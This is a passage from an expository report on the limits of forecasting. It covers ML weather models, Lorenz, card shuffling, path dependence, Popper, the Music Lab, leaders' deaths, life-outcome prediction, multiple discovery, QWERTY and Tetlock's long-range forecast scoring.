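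But nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find the right starting states. They offer the results only as proof that such starting states exist. Even this is doubtful, since a change to the starting state can also compensate for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting states into another machine-learning model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

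In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself. Over 36 starting dates, this reduced the error of ten-day forecasts by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting only the starting state. Correcting the model separately for each day of the forecast reduced the error by 87%. With enough adjustments after the event, a forecaster can therefore fit the weather closely without learning whether the starting state or the model was wrong. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit.

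Machine-learning weather models can forecast well and still be a poor guide to how predictable the atmosphere is, because they don't show the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute this to training data that leave out small and fast motions. They ran the published versions of Pangu-Weather, which step forward by 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours at a time. Tiny errors grew slowly in the 24-hour version, which was skilful for 9.3 days. In the one-hour version, which was skilful for only 2.0 days, tiny errors grew rapidly, much as in a physics-based model.

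The success of these models also shows how a theoretical limit can mislead. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an estimate that forecasters would need about 10³⁰ years of records to predict the weather from past data. The estimate applied only to finding a close match to today's weather in the records, but people took it as a limit on any forecasting from data. Models that don't need a close match now beat the best physics-based models on many measures after training on about 40 years of data.

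The two-week limit still roughly holds for real-time weather forecasts. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine leading AI models for a simulated year each. They report that such models do very well up to 15 days ahead but often become unstable in longer runs.

### Weather and climate

A forecaster in January can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, but not whether it will rain there on 20 July. Chaos makes the order of wet and dry days unpredictable, but averages depend on influences that change slowly or regularly, such as the height of the sun and the temperature of the sea.

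In a 1975 paper, Lorenz considered whether anyone could predict that the next winter, or the next century, will be colder than normal. Sea-surface temperature changes more slowly than the weather above it, so a forecaster who knows that the sea is unusually warm may know something about the average weather for as long as the warmth lasts. Averages over longer periods may also be predictable further ahead. Lorenz thought it conceivable that yearly averages could be predicted two years ahead and ten-year averages twenty years ahead. But he held that climate too eventually becomes unpredictable, because its averages never settle into an exact cycle.

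Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, use the same idea for weather forecasts two weeks to two months ahead. They argue that AI weather models get worse beyond two weeks largely because researchers train them to predict fine details that are unpredictable at that range. Their model predicts only the slowly changing components, and it is more accurate on several measures five to six weeks ahead than the physics-based forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

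Lorenz also discusses conditional predictions, such as what would happen to the climate if carbon dioxide doubled. A scientist can compare average weather in simulations with and without the extra carbon dioxide, and doesn't need to know the weather on any particular date. But the result is a forecast of the future climate only if someone also predicts how much carbon dioxide there will be. Similarly, someone who predicts that batteries will become cheaper if factories make more of them must also predict production to forecast the price.

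Conditional predictions came up in a class on forecasting that Tetlock taught for the website Edge. Tetlock (2015), in *Counterfactual History*, pointed out that investigators can explain an air crash in great detail but can't come close to predicting one. The political scientist Robert Axelrod agreed that they can't name the day of the next crash, but said they can predict that there will be fewer crashes if airlines monitor the tubes that measure airspeed, which had frozen on an Air France flight that crashed. Kahneman, who was also there, suggested the word "propensity" for a system's tendency to behave in a certain way, such as the fragility of a design. On this view, an engineer could know that a design is fragile without knowing when it will fail, which allows more prediction than Kahneman's remark about the three dictators.

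### Card shuffling

Tetlock recounted a rule about playing cards that Kahneman had brought up, and attributed it to Persi Diaconis, a statistician and magician. According to the rule, a perfectly ordered pack has no information left in it after about seven shuffles. Tetlock then asked how long it takes before no reliable signal about the future is left. In a tournament for IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, the best participants, called superforecasters, were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary participants were 80 days ahead. He added that hardly anyone does appreciably better than chance at five years.

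Dave Bayer and Diaconis published the shuffling result in 1992. They studied the riffle shuffle, in which the dealer cuts the pack roughly in half and interleaves the halves. Cards from the same half stay in order, though other cards may now lie between them. One shuffle therefore leaves at most two sequences in their original order, two shuffles leave at most four, and three at most eight. A thoroughly mixed pack of 52 cards has 26.5 such sequences on average, so an expert can easily tell it from a pack shuffled three times.

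To measure how much order remains, Bayer and Diaconis took the largest difference, for any event at all, between its probability in the shuffled pack and its probability in a perfectly random one. The measure runs from 1 for an ordered pack, to within a hair's breadth, down to 0 for a random one:

| Number of shuffles | Remaining order |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 0.33 |
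| 8 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.04 |

By this measure the order stays almost intact for four shuffles and then disappears quickly. But contrary to Tetlock's version, much information remains after seven shuffles. The mathematician Peter Doyle invented a patience game that a player should win half the time with a random pack. After seven shuffles of a new pack, she wins about 80% of the time. For some other games seven shuffles are plenty, so even with cards the horizon depends on what the player is trying to predict.

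Shuffling also leaves the contents of the pack unchanged, so a player who has no idea which card is on top still knows that it has a one in four chance of being a heart. Similarly, a forecaster at her horizon has only the base rate to go on.

As an analogy for history, the rule is a useful reminder that a signal can last for a while and then fade suddenly. But it doesn't show how many years ahead a forecast can be trusted. Bayer and Diaconis could calculate their figures because they knew exactly how each shuffle works. Nobody knows how many years of history correspond to one shuffle, and history, unlike a pack of cards, also gains new elements.

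### Path dependence

In some processes, unlike shuffling, an early accident has permanent effects. Lorenz thought the laws of physics might permit two different long-run climates, with chance determining which one prevails. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how early accidents could also have permanent effects when technologies compete.

In Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. But each technology becomes more attractive as more people use it, perhaps because there are more repair shops or compatible products. If a buyer's favourite is worth 10 points more to her than its rival, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds one point to its value, she will choose the rival only when it is at least 11 buyers ahead.

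Until that happens, all the buyers follow their own tastes, and A's lead goes up or down by one at random. Eventually one technology gets 11 ahead, which in this example takes 121 purchases on average, and from then on everyone buys the leader. At the beginning a forecaster can be certain that one technology will take over the market, but can give A only a 50% chance of doing so. If A gets five buyers ahead, its chance rises to 73%.

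The outcome depends on early luck only because popularity makes a technology more attractive. Without that effect, buyers would follow their own tastes, and A's share would settle near half whatever order they arrived in. Arthur also showed that the winner may be the technology that would have served people worse in the long run, although economists dispute whether the QWERTY keyboard is an example.

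The Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, is a simpler version in which neither side has to win completely. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls approaches a fixed value, but at the start every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely (a standard deviation of 0.29), so a forecaster knows almost nothing about the final share.

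Now suppose that the urn has reached 50 red and 50 blue balls. One more ball hardly changes the proportions, and the standard deviation of the final share is only 0.05. More generally, if the urn holds n balls and a share p of them are red, the standard deviation is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ (n + 1))

Nobody can predict the early draws, which have a very large effect on the shares, but the later shares are predictable. A forecast's accuracy depends mostly on how late in the process it is made, and much less on its lead time than it would in a chaotic system. With 50 balls of each colour in the urn, the standard deviation of one colour's share is about 0.035 after another hundred draws, and it stays below 0.05 however many more draws follow.

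The urn also shows that a forecast can be accurate without beating its baseline. The best prediction of the final share is always the current share, so no forecast can beat the "no change" rule. Measured against that rule, the forecast horizon is zero, even though a forecast made from 50 balls of each colour will usually be close. A company deciding which of two established standards to support needs only an accurate forecast, even if a simple rule could have produced it.

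However, inventors can bring a new technology to a market, which Pólya's urn cannot represent because its set of colors is fixed. A forecaster in 1980 might have predicted the market shares of the leading makers of photographic film quite well for some years, but she could not have used those shares to foresee the digital cameras that later replaced film.

### Popper and future knowledge

New inventions are at the centre of an argument that Karl Popper summarised in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. In outline it runs:

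1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Conclusion: nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper supports the second step with logic. If people could work out today what they will first discover tomorrow, they would have discovered it today. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain the prediction he has to describe a wheel, and by then he has already invented it. Better measurements and faster computers might remove a limit on forecasting the weather, but they wouldn't remove this one, because a computer that correctly predicted its own future discoveries would already have made them.

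Popper ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that they depend on new knowledge. He accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, much as Lorenz accepted conditional predictions of climate. Many technologies depend mainly on existing knowledge. Nobody could have predicted fission power stations in 1930, because physicists didn't discover fission until the end of 1938. By 1950 an engineer could expect them from known physics, although none was yet supplying a public grid. Popper's argument is therefore strongest for forecasts over periods long enough for someone to make a discovery and put it to use, and the time this takes varies greatly between technologies.

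Forecasters can also predict the effect of an invention without describing the invention, which is a good reply to Popper as a matter of logic. Someone can forecast that solar panels will be cheaper in 2040 without knowing what will make them cheaper, just as an insurer can forecast the number of house fires without knowing which houses will burn.

Such forecasts may still be wrong. An insurer has records of thousands of fires, most of them unconnected, and the causes of fires change slowly, but someone forecasting the price of solar panels has to assume that engineers will keep finding improvements at roughly the old rate. Popper distinguished trends from laws, so he could answer, as Lebow might, that a falling cost is just a trend and may stop. Logic can't establish how often such trends stop, but researchers have measured how far past cost trends deviated from their earlier path.

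The reply is much weaker when a forecast depends on one particular breakthrough, because averaging works only over many events. At best the forecaster can use a base rate. In Tetlock's class, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave quantum mechanics and nuclear fission as examples of discoveries that nobody expected. He wondered whether physics produces such surprises at a constant rate or whether the rate depends on the number of scientists. Nobody in the class offered a figure. A reliable figure would let people forecast how many surprises to expect in a century, but not what they would be.

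### Whether technology resembles these systems

Applying Lorenz's formula to technology would require knowing how fast errors grow in human affairs, which no one has measured. Meteorologists can estimate error growth by running a trusted model twice from slightly different starting states. Historians, who have no such model, can compare old forecasts with what happened, but the errors they find combine poor information about the starting point, mistaken theories and later accidents. Vonich and Hakim could not cleanly separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model even for weather, where the measurements are far better.

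Without that rate, the formula allows almost any horizon. A forecast whose errors start at 1% of the tolerated size lasts 6.6 years if they double every year and 33 years if they double every five. Errors also may not grow exponentially. When many independent accidents push an outcome in different directions, they partly cancel, and the typical error grows with the square root of time. An error that reaches 10% of the tolerated size after one year will reach the full size a little over three years later if it doubles every year, but not until year 100 if it grows with the square root of time.

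The launch date of one product is probably more like the weather on a particular day, while the worldwide cost of a product that many firms make is more like climate, partly because factories and power grids take years to replace. A contest between two standards may resemble Arthur's model, in which case a forecaster should wait until one of them has a clear lead. These comparisons suggest which forecasts are likely to stay accurate for longer, but not how many years longer.

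Technology also differs from all these systems in that people respond to forecasts about it. In Lebow's example, investors who act on a pattern in share prices destroy it, but acting on a forecast can also keep a pattern going. Chip makers used Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, to plan their research and investment. This probably helped the forecast come true and stay accurate for longer than it otherwise would have.

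## Experiments and historical tests of how much depends on chance

Researchers cannot rerun the twentieth century, so they use partial substitutes. They have started the same process several times under identical conditions, looked for accidents that removed one person and left everything else in place, and collected cases in which several people independently made the same invention. These studies cover small parts of history, but they quantify the role of chance.

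### Songs in parallel worlds

The experiment closest to a true rerun used pop songs. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors, mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight also saw how often earlier visitors to their own group had downloaded each song. Every song began with no downloads in every group, so the eight groups were eight histories with the same starting point. The group without counts provided a measure of each song's quality, in the limited sense of how much these listeners liked it when nobody influenced them.

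The researchers then compared each song's share of all downloads between every pair of groups. Shares would differ a little even if listeners ignored one another, since no two sets of people have the same taste. To allow for this, they repeatedly split the group without counts into random halves and compared those. Shares differed significantly more between the groups that saw the counts than between these halves. The differences grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid.

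Watts reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that the song "Lockdown" ranked 26th out of 48 among listeners who saw no download counts. It ranked first in one of the other groups and 40th in another.

Quality still mattered, since the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. According to Watts, a song among the five best had about a 50% chance of finishing among the five most downloaded, compared with about 10% for a song picked at random. Someone who knew the quality of every song could therefore forecast hits much better than chance, but would still be wrong about half of them. Studying the songs or listeners more closely wouldn't have helped, because every group had the same songs and interchangeable listeners. The remaining errors would be due to what Kahneman calls objective ignorance.

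In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts, so the least popular songs appeared most popular. The false ranking came true for most songs, but the very best ones eventually recovered.

Visitors to Music Lab could take part only once and couldn't discuss the songs. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, with their advertising and reviews. In technology markets, a buyer can measure how much energy a battery stores, so she depends less on other people's opinions, and a manufacturer can improve a product that is selling badly. But a messaging service becomes more useful as more people join it, which may make early popularity matter more than it did for songs.

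### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used the deaths of national leaders to test how much one person matters to a country. Comparing growth under different leaders would be misleading, because a bad economy can bring a leader down. Jones and Olken therefore considered only leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They found 57 usable cases between 1945 and 2000. For each, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with growth in the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death.

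Growth changes from one five-year period to the next even when the same person stays in charge. If leaders made no difference, the change across a death would have a variance of 2σ²/T, where σ is the usual variation in yearly growth and T is the number of years in each average. Jones and Olken found a variance 1.312 times as large. The excess gives an estimate of how much leaders differ:

√((1.312 − 1) × σ² ÷ T)

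With σ at 6 percentage points and T at five years, a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. Over ten years, that would make an economy about 16% larger. The estimate assumes that successors resemble the dead leader no more than anyone else would. If they tend to resemble him more, the true figure is higher.

Average growth barely changed after the deaths, because improvements in some countries offset declines in others. Neither the leader's age nor his time in office predicted whether growth would rise or fall. Someone who knew in advance that a leader would die could therefore have expected a bigger change in growth than usual, but could not have predicted its direction.

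The effect came from autocracies, where a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changed economic growth by 2.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies. They think the main reason is that democratic institutions constrain leaders. An elected leader has to satisfy voters and legislators, and parties competing for the same voters may choose similar leaders. Among autocracies, the effect was particularly strong in countries without political parties and much stronger in those without a legislature, which fits this explanation. But the test would also show no effect if a powerful leader's successor continued the same policies, so it doesn't prove that elected leaders are unimportant.

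Mao is one of the 57 leaders. China's economy grew by an average of 1.7% a year under him and 5.9% a year afterwards. Jones and Olken warn that any single comparison like this may be a coincidence. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) tried to measure individual leaders' effects on growth and found that few were statistically significant. The choice of leader can therefore matter a great deal to an economy even when nobody can say with confidence which leaders were good for it.

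In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Jones and Olken studied another kind of accident, whether an assassin succeeds. They collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. In 251, the attacker used a weapon, and 59 leaders died. Once a gun or a bomb has gone off, a leader's survival may depend on a few centimetres or minutes. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking.

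Jones and Olken compared countries where assassination attempts on leaders succeeded with countries where they failed. A country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt on one. They found no comparable effect for democratic leaders. The results for war were less clear, but killing a leader seemed to make small conflicts worse and perhaps to shorten intense ones. It is uncertain how much of the difference the killings themselves caused, since part of it could arise because autocrats who survive an attack crack down on their opponents.

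These findings give some support to Kahneman's premise about Hitler, Stalin and Mao, since all three were autocrats. But the difference was only 13 percentage points, so killing an autocrat usually did not change whether his country became more democratic. The evidence on war is weaker still. In their earlier paper, Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died naturally or by accident, though wars are too rare for 57 cases to show whether such deaths affect them.

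A death in office also differs from Kahneman's example because the leader has already shaped his country. If he had never been born, the effect might have been larger, because he would not have built his regime, or smaller, because a rival would have had decades to take his place.

### Predicting individual lives

Another way to look for the limits of prediction is to give skilled forecasters as much information as possible and see how well they do. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of one such test, a competition called the Fragile Families Challenge. It used a long-running study of families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams up to 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth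 to age nine. They also told the teams how half the children and their families were doing when the child was 15. The teams had to predict six outcomes at that age for the other families, including the child's school grades and whether the family had lost its home.

The organisers measured accuracy with R², which is 0 for always predicting the average outcome and 1 for perfect prediction. The best scores were about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many of the others. Three of its variables described the mother when the child was born, and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine.

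This might seem to show that the course of a life is mostly luck. But the competition tested only what a particular set of data could predict. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the average squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the squared gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. Better algorithms and larger samples reduce only the learning error. Irreducible error is irreducible only as long as the same facts are recorded about each person. A doctor who records only her patients' ages will think that heart attacks are largely a matter of luck. If she also measures blood pressure, she will be able to predict some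 of what she had attributed to luck.

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families in the Fragile Families study to find out what its data had missed. The best algorithm predicted average grades of 3.04 out of 4 for a girl they call Lola, but she reported 3.75. When Lola was young and her mother's life was chaotic, an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning. The survey could have asked about such neighbours but didn't. For a boy they call Charles, the algorithm predicted 3.15, but he reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and in the term his grades covered he did his lessons in the basement, where he often played video games instead. This happened after he was nine, so no survey at that age could have recorded it.

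Lola's case shows a limit of the data, and Charles's shows the effect of a long lead time. But the interviews didn't reveal any small set of obvious missing questions that would have made the predictions much better. These children's lives may have depended on many small influences, each important to only a few of them.

In a competition reported in *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), researchers predicted which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. Their forecasts were graded by F1, a score that is 1 for a perfect forecast and falls when the forecast misses people who have a child or wrongly names people who don't. The best model using survey answers scored 0.76. To estimate how much error chance alone must cause, Sivak and colleagues simulated the luck involved in conception, pregnancy and contraception. This luck alone would limit even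 an ideal forecaster to a score between 0.86 and 0.94. The gap between 0.76 and that limit could come from poor data, imperfect methods or other kinds of chance.

Much of the useful information came from a single question, whether and when people intended to have a child. A model using only the answers scored 0.64, and most of the survey entries failed to beat it. The best model trained on official records of about four million people scored only 0.59, partly because births were less common in that group. Technology forecasters might similarly learn more about the next three years from a company's plans for its next factory than from a large database of its past products.

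### Inventions with more than one inventor

Individuals may matter less to technology than to politics if several people are trying to solve the same problem. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz, for example, developed calculus separately. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) defines such cases as two or more scientists or inventors independently, and often simultaneously, arriving at a similar theory or invention. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), they argued that an invention becomes inevitable once the conditions for it are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. But they also thought, as Popper later argued, that nobody can know in advance what an invention will be.

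The sociologist Robert Merton developed this argument in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He thought that multiple discovery might be the normal pattern in science. He suggested that many discoveries have only one known discoverer because other researchers gave up when they read that somebody had beaten them.

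A list of duplicates can't prove that inventions are inevitable, because it leaves out the inventions that only one person made and the ones that nobody made. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that chance could produce much the same list. Suppose that many people each have a small, independent chance of making a certain discovery, and that on average μ of them succeed. The probability that exactly k people make it is then

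e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!

Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four and 17 had five or more. The ratio of 179 to 51 implies a μ of about 0.85. The formula then predicts about 11 discoveries with four discoverers and two with five or more, so it fits the common cases better than the rare ones.

If μ is 0.85, 43% of the possible discoveries are made by nobody during the period, 36% by one person, and 21% by two or more people. On these assumptions, if the first discoverer were removed, someone else would make the discovery during the same period in only 37% of cases. Hundreds of duplicates could therefore occur even if most discoveries depend on one person, at least for a while. The 43% is especially uncertain, because other versions of the chance model fit the duplicates equally well but give different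 figures for the discoveries that nobody makes.

More recent data suggest that quick duplication is fairly rare. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, describes a count of new technical terms in papers on evolutionary biology. Of 3,488 terms that appeared again in later years, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this figure is probably too high, since the same author may have written both papers.

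### How long an inventor's absence would delay a technology

When two people invent the same thing independently, the gap between them gives a first estimate of how much later the invention would have come without the earlier inventor. Sometimes there is no gap. The nineteenth-century historian of science William Whewell records that the mathematicians Clairaut and d'Alembert sent their work on the motion of three bodies under gravity to the French Academy of Sciences on the same day in 1747. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace also discovered natural selection independently, and Darwin published only after Wallace had found it. *Progression of the Inevitable* points out that if Darwin had died at sea on his voyage, Wallace would now have all the credit. In about a fifth of Merton and Barber's cases, the discoveries came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were ten or more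 years apart.

Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain both ran their first jet engines in 1937. An aircraft with von Ohain's engine flew on 27 August 1939, and one with Whittle's flew on 15 May 1941. The British programme didn't depend on von Ohain's work, so if he had never been born and Whittle had kept to the same schedule, the first jet flight would have come at most about 21 months later.

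The delay to useful aircraft would probably have been shorter. The Messerschmitt 262, Germany's first jet fighter, used an engine that a separate team at Junkers had designed, and Britain's first jet fighter entered service within months of it in 1944. The effect of removing Whittle instead is harder to assess, because Germans could read the patent he had applied for in 1930, and without him their work might have gone more slowly too.

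Gaps like this tend to underestimate the usual delay, because rivals often stop work when they hear that someone else has succeeded. Suppose it would take an average of ten years for a second inventor to appear, but after three years news of the first invention ends all rival work. If second inventors arrive at a steady rate, only 26% of inventions will have a second inventor, and the gaps between those pairs will average 1.4 years. A historian who studied only the pairs would conclude that inventors were much easier to replace than they were.

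The count of terms in evolutionary biology suggests longer delays than the jet engine does. On average, a new term first appears about halfway through the year, which leaves six months for a duplicate to appear that year. If duplicates arrive at a steady rate, a 5.6% chance of one within six months implies an average wait of eight or nine years. This estimate is very rough, since a new term isn't an invention and the true rate may rise as a field grows. But it suggests that losing one researcher could delay some ideas by closer to a decade than a year or two.

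### The QWERTY dispute

Even if a technology would have arrived without its inventor, an accident could still fix its design. The economist Paul David used the typewriter keyboard as an example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes developed the layout in the early 1870s for a machine whose type bars tended to jam. In David's account, later machines no longer had this problem, but by then typists had learned the layout. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. Arthur's model of competing technologies has the same kind of feedback.

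David believed this had kept out a better keyboard, which August Dvorak patented in 1936. He cited US Navy tests in which typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard did enough extra work to repay the cost of their training within ten days.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis rejected this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious faults in the Navy tests and pointed out that Dvorak, who had a financial interest in his keyboard, was a Navy expert on studies of this kind. They gave more weight to a test that Earle Strong ran for the US government in 1956. Strong retrained ten typists on Dvorak's keyboard, and they needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to get back to their old speed. He then gave further training to them and to ten QWERTY typists, and the QWERTY typists improved more. Liebowitz and Margolis also cited later research that put Dvorak's advantage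 at only about 2% to 6%. They added that QWERTY had competed against many other keyboards in its early years, so its success wasn't due to a lack of competition.

Strong's test was small, and supporters of the Dvorak keyboard have accused him of bias. But David's argument depends on the Dvorak keyboard being much better, and the evidence for that is weak. Suppose that retraining takes 100 hours and makes a typist 4% faster. She would need about 2,500 hours of typing, more than a year of full-time work, to make up the lost time. If the new keyboard made her 50% faster, she would need only 200 hours, and many employers would pay for the training. An accident can therefore entrench a slightly inferior design much more easily than a very bad one. A beginner with no habits to unlearn might still benefit from the better keyboard, so the accident may have made typists a few per cent slower.

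Whichever side is right about efficiency, QWERTY has lasted for about 150 years. A forecaster in 1870 could not have known which layout people would use in 1970, but a forecast of no change made in 1900 would have been accurate.

### Arrival, date, form and control

Chance can decide who controls a technology while hardly affecting when it arrives. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and on the same day Elisha Gray notified the patent office of a similar invention. Without Bell, the telephone would probably have arrived at about the same time. But his patents gave his company control of the American telephone business until they expired in the 1890s. Western Union, which had acquired Gray's rights, left the business in 1879 after a legal fight with Bell's company. A forecaster in 1875 might have expected somebody to send speech along a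 wire within a few years but couldn't have known which company would own the system.

Whether a technology arrives seems to depend least on chance, as long as the basic knowledge exists and several teams are trying to build it. Its date is less certain, since the jet engine and the figures from biology suggest that losing one person could move it by months to about a decade. Small accidents can settle details of its design, especially where people need a common standard, but a much better design has a good chance of replacing a poor one. Who controls the technology is probably the hardest to predict, because a difference of one day can decide who gets a patent and, as with the songs, a small early lead can grow.

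These estimates concern the loss of one inventor. A war, a ban or a funding cut can stop several inventors at once, though this is less likely if they work in different countries. The US Congress ended funding for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, but Britain and France were building Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. A forecaster in 1965 would therefore have been nearly right to expect supersonic airliners in service within about ten years, but wrong to expect them to become the usual way to cross the Atlantic. Noise and the cost of fuel limited their use more than the loss of any one person did.

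## Expert judgments scored five to twenty-five years later

Tetlock has collected political forecasts and scored them years later since the 1980s, and for a long time he drew a bleak conclusion from the results. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Gardner wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", apart from some lucky hits. The accuracy of the experts in his earlier research had "declined toward chance five years out", they wrote, and they attributed this to the butterfly effect. Open Philanthropy, which quotes the passage, notes that people sometimes cite that research as proof that nobody can forecast more than five years ahead. Tetlock also co-wrote a *Foreign Policy* article, quoted in Farnam Street's *the truth is that prediction is hard often impossible*, which put most experts only slightly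 ahead of "dart-throwing chimps" at five years.

In 2015 there was no evidence of skill at forecasting ten years ahead, and hardly any evidence against it, because almost nobody had scored forecasts that old.

### What Tetlock had tested by 2005

Tetlock described the earlier research in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each participant divided ten points among three possible outcomes of a political or economic question. For example, the outcomes could be that a country's economy would grow by less than 1.75%, by more than 3.25%, or by something in between. Tetlock then scored the answers for calibration and resolution.

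The experts were too confident. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, an interview with Nathan Labenz, Tetlock said that when experts were 85% sure of something, it happened roughly 65% or 70% of the time. Experts also struggled to do better than educated people from other fields. When Tetlock described the project to Kahneman in 1988, Kahneman predicted that the average expert would have a hard time beating an attentive reader of the *New York Times*.

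These findings provide little evidence about ten-year forecasts. Tetlock told Open Philanthropy that "long-term" in the book usually meant three to five years. Only a few ten-year forecasts had come due by then, and none of the 25-year ones. Accuracy was lower on the long-term questions than on the short-term ones, but the difference was smaller than Open Philanthropy's reviewer had expected from the way people describe the result. Accuracy that falls "toward" chance can also remain well above it.

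Tetlock and colleagues have since corrected the popular version of the book's findings. They wrote that it did not show that experts were no better than chimps, although the experts had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. It also did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years was futile, because it contained no data directly on that question.

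### The Good Judgment Project at one year

Tetlock's next research programme, the Good Judgment Project, competed in the IARPA tournament that produced the superforecasters. It selected and trained good forecasters, put them in teams and combined their answers. Its forecasts were much more successful than those of the 1980s experts, but most were for only one to six months ahead.

A few questions stayed open for longer, and the project's unpublished fourth-year report to IARPA compared accuracy at different lead times. Open Philanthropy reproduced the report's chart, which measures accuracy by AUC. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance at 375 days, and about as well as they did at 125 days. How far ahead people could forecast the same kinds of question therefore depended on who was forecasting.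 Open Philanthropy thought the results were at least compatible with a fairly slow decline in superforecasters' accuracy at longer lead times.

That extrapolation is fragile, partly because it stretches results from about one year to ten. Also, only questions that ran for more than a year could have forecasts 375 days before closing. If those questions were easier than shorter ones, superforecasters' accuracy would seem to decline less over longer forecasting periods than it really did.

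### The twenty-five-year study

By 2022, enough time had passed for Tetlock and colleagues to score two sets of forecasts that had been too recent to score in 2005. In 1988, 13 forecasters had judged how likely each of 21 candidates was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list of 21 and answered 40 questions about whether countries' borders would change.

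A country had to declare its weapons and carry out at least one verifiable test to count as a nuclear power. India and Pakistan did so in 1998, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. Because two of the three countries appeared on both lists, they accounted for five changes in 42 cases over 25 years, a base rate of 12%. A border change could come from a secession that at least one other state recognised, or from force or negotiation between neighbours. There were nine border changes in 40 cases, or 23%, including those between Ethiopia and Eritrea and between Russia and Ukraine.

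The researchers classed four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 as experts on proliferation. In 1997 they classed 11 of the 34 as experts on proliferation and nine as experts on borders. The experts had worked or published on the subject, and the others were well-educated generalists. Everyone spent about a minute on each country.

The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate rule uses the true frequency of change at each lead time as the forecast for every country, which nobody could have known in advance.

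| Subject and lead time | Base-rate rule | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Proliferation, all | 0.07 | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
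| Borders, all | 0.13 | 0.097 | 0.092 |

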